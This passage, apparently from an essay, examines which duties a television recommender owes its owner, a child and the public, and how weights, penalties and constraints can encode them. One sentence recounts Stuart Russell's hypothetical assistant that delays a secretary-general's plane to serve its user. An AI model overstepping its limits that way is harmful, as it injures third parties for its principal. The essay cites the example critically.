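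On either reading, the right to customise does more for the owner than an opt-out, because it lets the owner put things where they want them. Turning off personalisation replaces the firm's ranking with another that the owner didn't choose. But customisation also depends much more on the owner's effort, since a household that never opens the menu will keep the layout chosen by the manufacturer or by a streaming service that paid for its position.

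### Content that must have a place

Rules on prominence are based on the public's interest in what households watch. Article 7a of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows member states to ensure the "appropriate prominence" of media services of general interest, which typically include public broadcasters. Because the article doesn't require such rules, the firm's duty varies by country.

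In the United Kingdom, the Media Act 2024 requires television platforms that the government designates to carry the public service broadcasters' main apps and to give those apps and their content an appropriate degree of prominence. Ofcom provides guidance on what counts as appropriate. The news rule on the family's television sets a numerical level instead.

The prominence rule is the only one of the four duties that requires the firm to rank particular content above items the household may prefer. A duty to avoid harm removes some options and leaves the firm free to rank the rest. News is among the family's first three items only because of a prominence rule.

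The owner's right to customise can conflict with national prominence rules, and Article 20 of the Media Freedom Act states that the right does not affect national measures under Article 7a. One sensible way to reconcile the two is to apply the prominence rule to the layout that the household first sees and let the owner change it afterwards. The public broadcaster then gets a fair chance of being noticed, and an owner who moves its app to the last page has made a deliberate choice. But Article 20 doesn't specify this approach, and a country might design its rule to apply even after the owner makes changes, for example by reserving a permanent place for the app. Whether the owner can release the firm from such a duty depends partly on whom the duty is meant to serve.

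A prominence rule for apps is also easier to combine with the owner's wishes than one for programmes. An app can have a fixed tile at the top of the screen while the recommended rows below follow the owner's requests. If the rule applies inside the recommended row, each place given to news leaves one fewer for the documentaries the owner asked for.

### Whether the duties are too vague

The main complaint about duties of care is that firms can't tell what they require. DIGI, which represents large technology companies in Australia, called the new law too vague and the process behind it rushed. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, argued that the law relies on "undefined concepts of harm". An engineer needs to know how many sad videos in a row are too many. When the limit is unclear and the fine can reach 5% of global turnover, the cheapest response may be to suppress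 all sad videos, including those that help people.

Supporters reply that other industries already follow general standards. Sarah Hanson-Young, a Greens senator, compared the law to the rules for food producers and toy manufacturers. A toy maker has to make its toys safe without a list of every way they could harm a child. The Los Angeles jury was also able to decide what a "reasonable platform designer" would have done. Aashish Srivastava, a business law lecturer at Monash University, is more cautious. He told ACS that the law could strengthen accountability, but its effect will depend on how it defines breach, causation, recoverable harm and the available remedies.

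A precise rule, such as a limit of ten similar videos in a row, would let a firm show ten, then a cooking clip, then ten more. A general duty makes the firm responsible for the effect of the whole sequence, but it also lets the firm set its own limit, as TikTok did when it kept the tolerated amount of repetition as an internal standard that it can adjust. The better solution is probably to combine a general duty with a requirement that the firm record its threshold, the reason for it and how well it works. Engineers would then know what to build, and the regulator would have something definite to dispute.

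### Whether they restrict lawful speech

The other complaint is that these laws let governments influence what people see, even when the content is legal. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the new law "a blank check for political censorship". In the United States, the platforms make the argument in court. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges California's restrictions on personalised feeds for minors. Google, Meta and TikTok sued the state again in November 2026, over a law that bans companies from giving people under 16 access to potentially addictive features.

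Firms have a serious argument under American law that their ranking is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts according to its own standards as expression that the Constitution protects. But the Court expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how people behave online, without regard to the platform's own standards. A firm that ranks only by predicted viewing time may therefore have a weaker claim to be speaking than one that promotes what it considers good journalism. The more a firm insists that its ranking is its own speech, the harder it also becomes to claim under Section 230 that any harm came from somebody else's content, as TikTok found in the *Anderson* case.

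The Commission's officials reply that they aren't asking TikTok to remove anything. The videos would remain available to anyone who looks for them, and only the repetition would change. This answers the charge of censorship in its plain sense, but not completely, because somebody still has to decide which subjects become harmful when repeated. A bereaved person may find a long series of videos about sadness comforting, and a rule that breaks up the series will take away something lawful that they value.

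The objection has less force when the duty is to obey the user. If somebody presses "not interested" on videos about dieting and the law requires the platform to respect that, no official has to judge whether those videos are good or bad for anyone. Hiding stunts from a child requires a judgement about content, but most people share it. The objection is strongest against a prominence rule, because the state selects which broadcasters benefit. Defenders of the rule can answer that someone always selects what goes at the top of the screen, and that a broadcaster with legal obligations to the public has a better claim to that position than whoever paid for it. That reply is stronger where the government can't influence the broadcaster's news.

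## Whether the owner can release the firm from a duty

A person can normally release others only from duties owed to that person, and the firm has duties to several people. Suppose the owner of a family's television asks it for stunt videos at eleven at night, while the ten-year-old is asleep, and tells it to stop showing public-service news. Although the owner is an adult who paid for the set, this clear request does not necessarily settle both matters.

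### Claims and waivers

Philosophers and lawyers still analyse such cases with terms from an American legal theorist, Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* defines the four basic ones like this:

- *A* has a claim that *B* does something if and only if *B* has a duty to *A* to do it.
- *A* has a privilege to do something if and only if *A* has no duty not to do it.
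- *A* has a power if and only if *A* can change these positions, either *A*'s own or somebody else's.
- *B* has an immunity if and only if *A* cannot change *B*'s positions.

A person who waives a claim uses a power. For example, a homeowner has a claim that the neighbour stay off the property. If the homeowner invites the neighbour in for the evening, the homeowner waives that claim for that time, and the neighbour gains a privilege to enter. The homeowner also has an immunity, because a passer-by cannot waive the claim on the homeowner's behalf.

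A directed duty is one that corresponds to somebody's claim. If the firm breaks one, it wrongs the person with the claim and will normally owe them an apology and compensation. Other duties are not directed. Rich people may have a moral duty to give to charity, but they don't owe it to anyone in particular, so no single person can release them from it.

Conflicts between the owner's wishes and the firm's duties therefore fall into four groups.

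| Whom the duty protects | Example on the family's television | Can the owner waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, in ordinary matters | The firm spaces out stunt videos to avoid monotony, but the owner wants ten in a row | Yes |
| The owner, when the injury could be serious or the consent is poor | At 1 a.m. the owner switches off a bedtime limit after weeks of trying to watch less | Disputed |
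| Another user | The owner asks for stunt videos while the child is in the room | No |
| The public | The owner wants no news among the first three items | No, unless the law gives the owner that power |

In ordinary matters, the owner can usually release the firm from a duty. *Notes on a utilitarian justification of rights* gives the examples of boxers, skydivers and patients who try experimental treatments. They can all waive their claim to especially careful treatment, although nobody can waive the right not to be murdered. If adults can consent to physical risks like these, they can surely consent to recommendations that make for a monotonous evening.

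A waiver covers only what the person agreed to, so an owner's request is not a general release. A boxer accepts punches within the rules, and an owner who asks for stunt videos accepts seeing people fall off roofs. But the owner hasn't agreed to let the firm keep the videos playing until three in the morning or sell the owner's viewing history to an insurer.

### The child and the public

The firm can show the owner stunt videos at eleven at night without a waiver, because the child is asleep. Its duty to the child applies again at four the next afternoon. Nothing the owner said the night before releases the firm from that duty, because the child has an immunity against other people waiving the child's claim.

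The firm therefore needs to link the request to the owner rather than to the television. It also needs to keep the late-night viewing out of the household's shared history. Otherwise, an hour of watching stunts at midnight will raise the predicted viewing time for stunts, and the software will offer more of them to the child after school.

The owner is also the child's parent, and parents make many decisions for their children. Meta's settlement with the American states, for example, lets them lift its time limits for teenagers. But parents are supposed to use this authority for the child's benefit, whereas people can waive their own claims for a bad reason or for none. So the firm can reasonably treat a parent's permission as evidence that a mild stunt show suits this child, but not as a release from responsibility for a video that dares children to jump off a garage. The parent has no authority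 over a friend's child who is visiting.

The news rule protects people outside the household. In *Some Ruminations on Rights*, Thomson discusses Robert Nozick's view that redistributive taxes violate citizens' rights. She remarks that he could hardly object if the citizens had unanimously asked the government to withhold the money. He objects to making unwilling people pay. Unanimous consent can remove an objection that remains when only one person consents, and one household can't consent for everyone who benefits from a well-informed public.

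Even the broadcaster may be unable to release the firm. People often benefit from a duty without having a claim to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone whose spouse holds a winning lottery ticket has a strong interest in the payment but no right that the lottery pay their spouse. A public broadcaster gains viewers from a prominence rule, but if the rule exists for the sake of viewers, the broadcaster can't excuse the firm from it.

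If a prominence rule covers only the first layout, the firm has already done its duty by the time an owner moves the news, so the owner isn't waiving anything. If the rule covers every recommended row, the firm has to refuse the owner's request to move the news, and should tell the owner so.

### Protecting owners from themselves

Suppose the owner, after several failed attempts to get more sleep, sets the television to stop recommending programmes at midnight. At 1 a.m., in the middle of a true-crime series, the owner switches the limit off. The firm's duty of care covers foreseeable harm from compulsive viewing. Does switching off the limit waive that duty?

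Philosophers disagree about whether unwaivable claims can exist. On the will theory of rights, a right makes its holder what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "a small scale sovereign", who can decide whether other people must do their duty. A right that its holder can't waive is therefore impossible. On the interest theory, a right protects its holder's interests, so it can be unwaivable if the holder is better off without the power to waive it, as with the right not to be enslaved. One difficulty for the will theory is that young children surely have rights but can't exercise that kind of control. Anyone who thinks a small child can have a claim against the firm has a reason to doubt the will theory.

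Gopal Sreenivasan combines the two theories. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person with a claim has as much control over the other party's duty as serves that person's own interests. This fits the television well, because owners gain a lot from choosing their own programmes and very little from being able to sign away protection against a serious injury they can't foresee. *The Power of Consent* (Healey 2016) likewise argues that people's interests explain why consent matters. If so, consent should matter less when giving it doesn't serve those interests.

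This reasoning risks paternalism, which *Paternalism* (Suber 1999) defines as acting for another person's good without their consent. Refusing to switch off the bedtime limit is paternalistic towards the owner, but hiding stunts from the child isn't, because it protects somebody else.

Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that allowing it tends to do more harm in the long run than refusing it altogether. The second is that it violates a right of autonomy, whatever its consequences. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds versions of both arguments in John Stuart Mill and thinks neither rules out paternalism completely. In his view, an argument from consequences can create only a presumption against paternalism, since there may be exceptions, and even an argument from the absolute value of free choice allows some kinds of interference.

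The practical argument against overriding people's requests for their own good is particularly strong when a firm does the overriding, because the firm knows the owner mainly through viewing data and has money at stake. If an owner asks for less true crime and the firm keeps recommending a true crime series because it "relaxes" them, the firm gains viewing time. An override that reduces viewing time is less suspicious.

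Soft paternalism avoids much of the conflict with autonomy. According to Arneson, it permits interference only when the person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. Compulsive viewing may not be substantially voluntary. Brown describes an addict who tries and fails to quit as the standard example of someone acting against desires they endorse on reflection. The viewer in the two-selves model who has had enough but keeps watching is in a similar position.

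But compulsion mostly undermines the consent that a firm infers from viewing. If an owner watches six hours of true crime compulsively, the firm has reason to doubt that they want more, but the compulsion doesn't cast doubt on a calm request for less. Soft paternalism therefore usually supports following the owner's stated preference. Applying it is difficult only when the compulsion affects the request itself, as it may at 1 a.m.

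A firm could abuse this argument by calling any choice it dislikes compulsive. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope accuses even Joel Feinberg, a leading writer on the subject, of stretching soft paternalism to cover interference with choices that people make autonomously. To avoid this, the firm needs evidence of compulsion other than the choice itself. Long hours of use aren't enough, because the owner may be ill in bed and glad of the company. Repeated reversals would be better evidence, such as the owner switching the limit off at night and back on at breakfast nine times in a month.

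When the owner sets the bedtime limit, the television can offer a choice between allowing it to be lifted immediately and allowing this only after a night's sleep. If the owner chooses the delay, the firm can refuse a request to lift the limit at 1 a.m. without imposing its own view, because the owner decided in advance how to treat that request. If the owner never chose a delay, the firm could ask once whether they are sure and then lift the limit.

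Serious physical danger is different. Suppose an adult owner asks for videos about extreme fasting. The firm can decline to recommend them, tell the owner so and leave them available through search. The owner still has the privilege of watching them, but it is doubtful that anyone has a claim to have a company recommend something likely to injure them. Suber describes the means of paternalism as coercive, and leaving a video out of a recommended row is hardly coercion if the owner can find it in a few seconds.

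### What a signed waiver is worth

If an owner accepts all the risks on a set-up screen, American product law gives that agreement little effect when somebody is hurt. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a seller's disclaimer or a buyer's waiver does not bar or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to a person from a new product. The rule rests on a presumption, stated in the official comments, that most buyers lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves. The comments leave open whether well-informed buyers with real bargaining power, perhaps acting through a consumer group, could give up some protection in exchange for something else.

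*Florida Court Declines to Find Exculpatory Clauses Preclude Strict Products Liability Claims* (Brothers, 2023) describes a case in which a buyer's release protected the seller from some claims but not others. A man bought a motorcycle and signed a contract releasing the shop from liability for injury, including injury caused by its negligence. He crashed after the motorcycle began to wobble violently. Both sides agreed that he had released his negligence claims, but the court let him sue under strict liability, which holds a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller was careful. The court reasoned that public policy forbids sellers to contract out of that responsibility. Other states have different rules.

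If the family's television catches fire, a waiver on the set-up screen probably won't protect the manufacturer. It's less clear whether a waiver would protect the firm if a ranking causes harm. The Restatement doesn't count services as products, and most courts have refused to hold booksellers strictly liable for the information in a book. The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube was for negligence, the kind of claim the Florida buyer had signed away. So an adult's signature might protect the firm from some lawsuits over its recommendations, but it wouldn't release the firm from its duty to the child, who didn't sign anything.

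In *"Waive" Goodbye to Tort Liability*, Ausness calls the present rule paternalistic and argues that the law should let people waive tort liability when they buy products, since it already allows such waivers, reluctantly, under negligence and warranty law. A buyer who would prefer a cheaper television to a right to sue might agree.

That argument works best when buyers can judge the risk. Television buyers can't, because the ranking objective is invisible to them and the firm will change it many times after the sale. Somebody who signs a waiver at purchase accepts the effects of formulas that nobody has written yet. The Restatement's reason for distrusting waivers therefore applies to a recommender at least as well as to a motorcycle, even where the Restatement's rule doesn't apply.

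### The duty of loyalty

A firm can serve the owner badly without injuring them, for instance by filling the screen with mediocre programmes from whichever studio pays it most. A duty of care might not cover this, but a duty of loyalty would, because it requires the firm to put the owner's interests ahead of its own when they conflict. Lawyers, doctors and trustees have this duty because they are fiduciaries, people whom the law holds to a high standard because others have to trust them.

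The law professor Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms should become "information fiduciaries" of their users. His collaborator Jonathan Zittrain explains the idea in *How to Exercise the Power You Didn’t Ask For* (Harvard Business Review, 2018). A loyal platform could still advertise dog food to dog owners, but it couldn't push payday loans at people it had identified as vulnerable. A navigation app would be disloyal if it called a route the best because the route passed a burger restaurant that paid commission. The equivalent on the family's television would be a row of "top picks for you" in which the firm had moved up its own channel's programmes.

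In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that the firm's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders. Most large platforms are incorporated in Delaware, and Khan and Pozen argued that shareholders would still come first under Delaware law, so either users would get a weakened duty or lawmakers would have to rewrite corporate law. They also doubted that a company could be loyal to users when its profits depend on exploiting their attention and data, and feared the proposal would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up.

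Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that directors have to keep the company within the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply even at the shareholders' expense, and corporate law would support the users' claim. He points out that Goldman Sachs and BlackRock often act as fiduciaries for their customers, even though their directors owe loyalty to shareholders. He also thinks a strong motive for self-interest doesn't rule out a fiduciary duty, since it is often the reason for having one. He accepts that a strict duty could force platforms to change their business and give up some income.

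Tuch seems right that the two duties are legally compatible. But his main reply depends on the law imposing a duty to users. A firm that merely promises loyalty in an advertisement can't give that reply to a shareholder who asks why viewing time is down. Even with such a law, shareholders will want the firm to interpret its duty as narrowly as it can, and owners who can't see the objective will find it hard to contest that interpretation.

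Disloyalty is also hard to define. Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, agrees that recommenders should be loyal primarily to their users, but observes that platforms have a financial interest in almost everything they recommend. Spotify, for example, has different deals with different music companies. Banning every conflict of interest would therefore ban most recommendations, but the duty would become meaningless if vague disclosure were enough to excuse any conflict. For search engines, Grimmelmann proposes a test of subjective dishonesty, under which the company acts wrongly if it returns results other than those it believes users will find most relevant.

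He admits that it is hard to establish what a large company believes. A recommender may make this easier because it stores its estimates as numbers. If the firm's software gives the documentary a fit of 0.9 and the sitcom 0.5, but the firm ranks the sitcom higher because a studio paid, the firm has not followed its own estimate of what the owner wanted. Comparing rankings with estimates is a useful test only if the estimates measure what the owner wants. A firm that defined fit as predicted minutes could pass the test while ignoring every request.

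### The owner's words or the owner's interests

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) distinguishes two legal models of loyalty. Under the obedience model, a fiduciary follows instructions, as a lawyer generally has to even when a client's wishes look like a mistake. Under the best-interests model, the fiduciary uses its own judgement for the person's benefit, so a trustee looking after a teenager's inheritance can refuse to spend it on a sports car.

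The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog favour the best-interests model for online platforms, because consumers can't understand these complex systems well enough to give complete instructions or to check what happens to them. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case a user deleted them by accident. They add that a fiduciary can't discharge its duty just by getting consent, since screen design can manipulate people into agreeing. So an owner who presses "accept" under a paragraph about sponsored recommendations hasn't released the firm from its duty of loyalty.

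The two models can rank the five programmes differently. If the firm follows the owner's stated preferences, the order at eleven at night is documentary, stunts, sitcom, news, true crime. Suppose the firm instead ranks the programmes by its estimate of how much good each will do the owner, with 0.8 for the documentary, 0.7 for news, 0.6 for the sitcom, 0.3 for stunts and 0.2 for true crime. News then rises from fourth to second and stunts fall from second to fourth, although the owner asked for stunts ahead of news. The firm may sincerely believe that its order is better for the owner, but if it also owns a news channel, nobody will be able to tell whether it does.

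Zittrain tries to keep both models. He wants platforms to act on what users want instead of what society wants for them, and would give colourful, opinionated material to people who prefer it to accuracy. But he would bar payday-loan advertisements aimed at vulnerable people, even though some of these people would eagerly click on them.

In *AI loyalty*, Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) apply the idea to AI assistants. They call a system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and prioritises the user's interests. Their criteria include disclosing the system's goals and, preferably, letting users adjust the balance between them. They also recommend learning the user's values from revealed preferences and asking the user questions where needed. Learning from revealed preferences would serve this owner poorly, because a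 system trained on their viewing record would recommend true crime again.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant whose loyalty to its user goes too far. The user has accidentally arranged two dinners for the same evening, one with his wife and one with a visiting secretary-general, so the assistant delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that users could set how much weight an advanced assistant gives to other people, above a required minimum. On the television, the required minimum would cover the child's safety, and no setting could lower that minimum.

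Benthall and Shekman turn fiduciary duties into six questions for designers. They don't discuss televisions, but their procedure might go like this for the family's set.

| Step | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What is the system for, and what roles do people have? | Home entertainment for a parent who gives instructions and a child who doesn't |
| Identification | Whose interests must it serve? | The parent's and the child's, but not the advertisers' |
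| Assessment | How does the firm learn those interests? | From requests, surveys and viewing, plus a general standard of what is safe for children |
| Aggregation | What happens when they conflict? | The child's safety comes first, and the firm divides the remaining choices impartially |
| Loyalty | Does the ranking serve those interests? | No sponsored title displaces one that suits the household better |
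| Care | How cautious should the firm be? | More cautious whenever a child may be watching |

The aggregation step is the most doubtful, because Grimmelmann thinks the fiduciary model fails when users' interests are opposed. He argues that if YouTube has to balance the people who make videos against the people who watch them, it isn't truly a fiduciary to either. But trustees often serve several people with conflicting wishes under a duty of impartiality, which allows unequal treatment as long as favouritism and self-interest don't affect the balance. A parent and child who share a television are more like the beneficiaries of a family trust than like a buyer and a seller, so the duty could plausibly work within a household. It offers little help with the firm's duties to broadcasters or the public.

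When an owner gives a clear instruction about their own viewing, it is better for the firm to obey it than to act on its own view of the owner's best interests. Adults are entitled to make choices that the firm thinks are worse for them, and a firm with money at stake is a poor judge of what is good for them. The best-interests model is more useful where the owner has said nothing. Few people will give instructions about how long the television waits before starting the next episode, whether a sponsored title looks like an ordinary recommendation, or how long the firm keeps their viewing history. A loyal firm would choose what the owner would choose if they understood the options, and would let them change those choices later.

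## Combining wishes and duties in one score

A firm that knows which duties the owner can waive still has to make the software carry out the rest, along with the owner's requests. It can use a weighted sum, a constraint or a priority order. On the family's television, all three can start from the earlier sum of predicted minutes and weighted fit, with the minutes now divided by 60 to put the two parts on a similar scale:

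*score* = *minutes*/60 + *w* × *fit*

The weight *w* sets how much predicted viewing the firm would give up for a better fit with the owner's requests. With *w* = 1, the firm would give up an hour to replace a programme that doesn't fit the requests at all with one that fits them perfectly.

### Adding everything up

True crime leads the documentary by 0.3 on minutes and trails it by 0.8 on fit, so the documentary ranks higher once *w* exceeds 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. At *w* = 1, the order is stunt videos, documentary, sitcom, true crime, news. This is close to what the owner asked for, but it violates both of the firm's duties. Raising *w* further does little for the child. The documentary overtakes the stunt videos only when *w* exceeds 5, and even then the stunt videos rank second because the owner likes them.

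A weighted sum always produces a ranking, needs almost no computing time and lets a large gain on one goal make up for a small loss on another. This suits goals that are matters of degree. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender, according to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025). The weight makes a programme with slightly less public value rank slightly lower, as it probably should.

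The effect of a weight, however, depends on the scale of the quantity it multiplies. Suppose the engineers install a more cautious fit model, which gives the documentary 0.6 and true crime 0.4. With *w* still at 1, true crime scores 1.2 and the documentary 1.1, so the owner's request no longer works.

Maëtz, Guillet and Cavallaro (2026) built a film-scheduling tool for the Swiss broadcaster RTS, described in *Contextual Scalarisation Thompson Sampling for multi-objective decisions in public media*. The tool scores films on audience, diversity, novelty, competition from other channels and expiring rights, and it learns different weights for different time slots. They acknowledge that the scales of these scores affect the weights. In a test on 75 past decisions, the tool's ten suggestions included a film that met the schedulers' criteria for the slot 74 times, compared with 69 for fixed weights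 set by experts and 61 for ranking by audience alone. The fixed weights included the exact film the schedulers had picked slightly more often (15 times against 14).

The family's television could also use different weights at four in the afternoon and at eleven at night. But the RTS tool's weights always add up to 1, so putting more weight on audience means putting less on something else. Reducing the weight on novelty is tolerable, but reducing the weight on a child's safety is not.

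The firm could let the owner set *w*, though people don't always choose what their own weights produce. Dokoupil, Peska and Boratto (2023), in *Looks Can Be Deceiving*, gave 106 people sliders for relevance, novelty and diversity over eight rounds of film recommendations. People picked 37% of the films from a list ranked by relevance alone, compared with 19% and 26% from two kinds of list that used their weights. However, people who picked more films from the weighted lists in the early rounds tended to rate later recommendations higher, so the lower percentages don't prove that the weights were wrong.

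### Penalties and caps

The firm could try to protect the child within the same sum by subtracting a penalty from the stunt videos' score whenever the child may be watching.

| Programme | Score at *w* = 1 | With a penalty of 1.3 on stunts | Same penalty, stunts predicted at 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stunt videos | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Documentary | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sitcom | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
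| True crime | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| News | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The penalty puts the stunt videos last, but if a new series doubles their predicted viewing to 120 minutes, they rank first again. The penalty therefore fails on the evening when the household is most likely to watch them.

Facebook had this problem. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post article on leaked documents, reports that the company could halve the score of a post that its software classified as bad. This pushed most such posts far down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top. Facebook eventually stopped counting angry reactions, which had more effect. Users began to see less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on the site didn't fall.

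A cap on the predicted minutes makes a penalty reliable. If the software counts at most 60 minutes, every programme scores between 0 and 2 at *w* = 1 before any penalty, so a penalty above 2 always puts the stunt videos below everything else. The cap also helps the owner by keeping the new true-crime series behind the documentary. With 96 predicted minutes, the series would score 1.7 and beat the documentary without the cap, but the cap lowers its score to 1.1.

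This guarantee holds only while the limits on the score stay the same. If an engineer later raises *w* to 2, scores can reach 3 and a penalty of 2.1 may no longer be enough. Even when a stunt video is ranked last, a child can scroll to the end of a row of five. Excluding the stunt videos before scoring works for every prediction and every weight, provided that the software can recognise a dangerous stunt and detect when the child may be watching.

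### The price of a constraint

An exclusion is the simplest kind of constraint. In general, the software solves this problem:

choose the slate *S* that maximises *score*(*S*), subject to *g*ₖ(*S*) ≥ *c*ₖ for every rule *k*

Each *g*ₖ measures a property of the slate, such as the number of news programmes in the first three places, and *c*ₖ is the minimum the rule allows. For simplicity, a slate's score here is the total for its first three programmes.

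With the stunt videos excluded, the best three are the documentary, the sitcom and true crime, with a total score of 3.4. The news rule replaces true crime with news, which lowers the total by 0.3 to 3.1. That drop is equivalent to 18 minutes of predicted viewing.

A bonus of just over 0.3 for news would produce the same slate. But if the prediction for true crime rises to 60 minutes, its score rises to 1.1 and news needs a bonus of more than 0.5. If the firm set the bonus at 0.55 to be safe, news would score 1.15 on an ordinary evening and take second place from the sitcom, although the rule only requires third.

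The bonus that is just large enough is known as a Lagrange multiplier, written *λ*. To find it, the firm moves the rule into the score:

*L*(*S*, *λ*) = *score*(*S*) + *λ* × (*n*(*S*) − 1)

Here *n*(*S*) is the number of news programmes in the first three places. A slate loses *λ* if it has no news programme and nothing if it has one. For any *λ*, the software can find the best slate by adding *λ* to the score of every news programme and sorting as usual. The smallest *λ* that gets news into the first three places equals the score that the household gives up to meet the rule, and it changes from one request to the next.

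| Evening | Third place without the rule | Price of the news rule |
|---|---|---|
| Child watching, usual predictions | True crime (0.9) | 0.3 |
| Child watching, true crime predicted at 60 minutes | True crime or sitcom (1.1) | 0.5 |
| Owner alone at eleven, stunts allowed | Sitcom (1.1) | 0.5 |
| Child watching on election night, news predicted at 45 minutes | News is already second | 0 |

No fixed bonus is right for all four evenings. If the software instead checks each slate against the rule, it departs from the owner's wishes by the right amount every time, without anyone having to calculate that amount.

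A single weight suits a rule about a total over many slates. *Online Ranking with Constraints* (Shah, Soni and Chevalier, 2017) describes a web portal that has promised its publishing partners a certain number of clicks. The method solves the ranking problem on a sample of past visits to find one weight for each promise. The portal then multiplies that weight by the clicks it expects an article to bring the partner, and adds the result to the article's ranking score. It recalculates the weights when the promises or the predictions change.

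This approach keeps the promise where doing so causes the smallest loss. If the television needed news in the first three on only two of the four evenings in the table, a penalty slightly over 0.3 would be enough, and the total loss would be 0.3, compared with 1.3 for meeting the rule on all four evenings. The method is sensible for clicks but would be a terrible way to handle dangerous stunts, because a rule about the total would let the software show them to some children as long as it hid them from enough others.

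### Constraints in working systems

YouTube uses weights of this kind to keep secondary measures above set levels, or guardrails. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software shows a small fraction of viewers randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records their responses. It tests many combinations of weights on these data, keeps the smallest weights that meet every guardrail, and repeats the process regularly, for example once a day. If the ordinary ranking already meets a guardrail, the weight is zero, as it was for the news rule on election night.

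The researchers tested the system on a version of the ranking model that they knew would lower one of the measures. The measure fell by 13.40% with a manually set weight and by 2.25% with the recalculated weight. This is a large improvement but not full compliance, since routine retraining of the model moves the measure by only about 0.8%. The system also depends on accurate simulations. Across 100 past experiments, the simulations' predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the measure's actual change in the live product.

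Spotify has tested a method that adjusts the price within a single playlist. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, start with a model that picks tracks one at a time. They want at least *R* of the *K* tracks to come from a designated group, so they add *λ* to the relevance score of every track in the group. After *k* picks, of which *B* came from the group, the price becomes

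*λ* = *λ*₀ × exp(−*η* × (*B* − *kR*/*K*))

The term *kR*/*K* is the number of designated tracks the playlist should have after *k* picks, and *η* sets how fast the weight *λ* adjusts. Suppose the target is 3 designated tracks out of 10, and *λ*₀ and *η* are 1. If the first pick is outside the group, the playlist is behind schedule and *λ* rises to 1.35. If the first pick is in the group, *λ* falls to 0.50 and relevance counts for more in the next pick.

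In an experiment with about a million users, this method raised the designated group's share of listening by 5.44% compared with ranking by relevance alone, while a fixed weight raised it by 3.60%. The adjustable weight didn't reduce total minutes played, and it raised the rate at which people skipped tracks by 0.16%, compared with 0.42% for the fixed weight. It tended to put a designated track near the top of the list and then favor the group less further down.

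The method doesn't guarantee that every playlist meets the target. A larger *η* reduces the shortfall but can make the tracks less relevant. For a rule as simple as the news rule, reserving a place is safer. Moor and colleagues don't disclose what the designated content is, calling it sensitive, so readers can't tell whether the target served the public or the firm's income.

A company's staff may also find it easier to agree on a constraint than on an exchange rate between objectives. Wu and Yan (2026), in *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments*, describe how LinkedIn decides how much free service a job advertisement gets before the employer has to pay. LinkedIn wanted more employers to pay without losing the interest of job seekers, and different teams were responsible for the two measures. The firm maximised the first measure subject to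 a limit on the fall in the second, instead of negotiating weights. By predicting the two effects separately, it reduced the risk to job seekers' engagement by more than 10% for the same gain from employers. Somebody still had to choose the limit, though, and a limit that is too loose has no effect.

Constraints usually involve a trade-off, though Spotify's result might suggest otherwise. In earlier simulations of online marketplaces, a platform could treat sellers more fairly without making buyers worse off. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) found in *Equity by Design?* that fairer treatment did make buyers worse off once each buyer received several recommendations instead of one. Moderate guarantees for sellers still improved some simulated business measures, because they moved attention away from sellers who already had plenty.

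### A compromise that no weights choose

Weighted sums also have a limitation that better tuning can't remove. Suppose the television can show one of three slates, and the firm rates each from 0 to 1 on how well it serves the owner and, separately, the public.

| Slate | Owner | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All documentaries | 1 | 0 |
| All news | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the weights on the two goals are *a* and *b*, the two extreme slates score *a* and *b*, and the mixed slate scores 0.45 × (*a* + *b*). The larger of *a* and *b* is at least half their sum, so one of the extreme slates always beats the mixed one. Even with equal weights of 1, the mixed slate scores 0.9 and each of the others scores 1.

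Such an option is called unsupported, and it can arise whenever the choices are separate items instead of points on a smooth scale (Ceyhan, 2026, *ParetoChat*). *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows the same problem in engineering design. When the middle compromises fell short of a straight line between the extremes, the weighted sum jumped from one extreme to the other, while three other formulas could reach the middle. One of them sets a target for each goal and scores an option on the goal where it does worst relative to the target. With equal targets, that formula would choose the mixed slate.

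A constraint that requires at least 0.4 on both goals also selects the mixed slate, but only if the software checks whole slates against it. The mixed slate never wins if the firm instead adds the public's rating, multiplied by a weight *λ*, to the owner's. The documentaries then score 1, the news scores *λ* and the mixed slate scores 0.45 + 0.45*λ*, so the documentaries win when *λ* is below 1 and the news wins when it is above 1. The news rule avoids this problem because it concerns a single place, which a large enough bonus will always fill.

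The mixed slate is not always the best choice. If the television alternates between the two extreme slates, each goal averages 0.5, compared with 0.45 under the mixed slate. Alternating would be fine for a duty that concerns what a household sees over a month, but not for a duty that applies every evening or for an owner who sits down on a night with nothing but news.

### Putting one goal first

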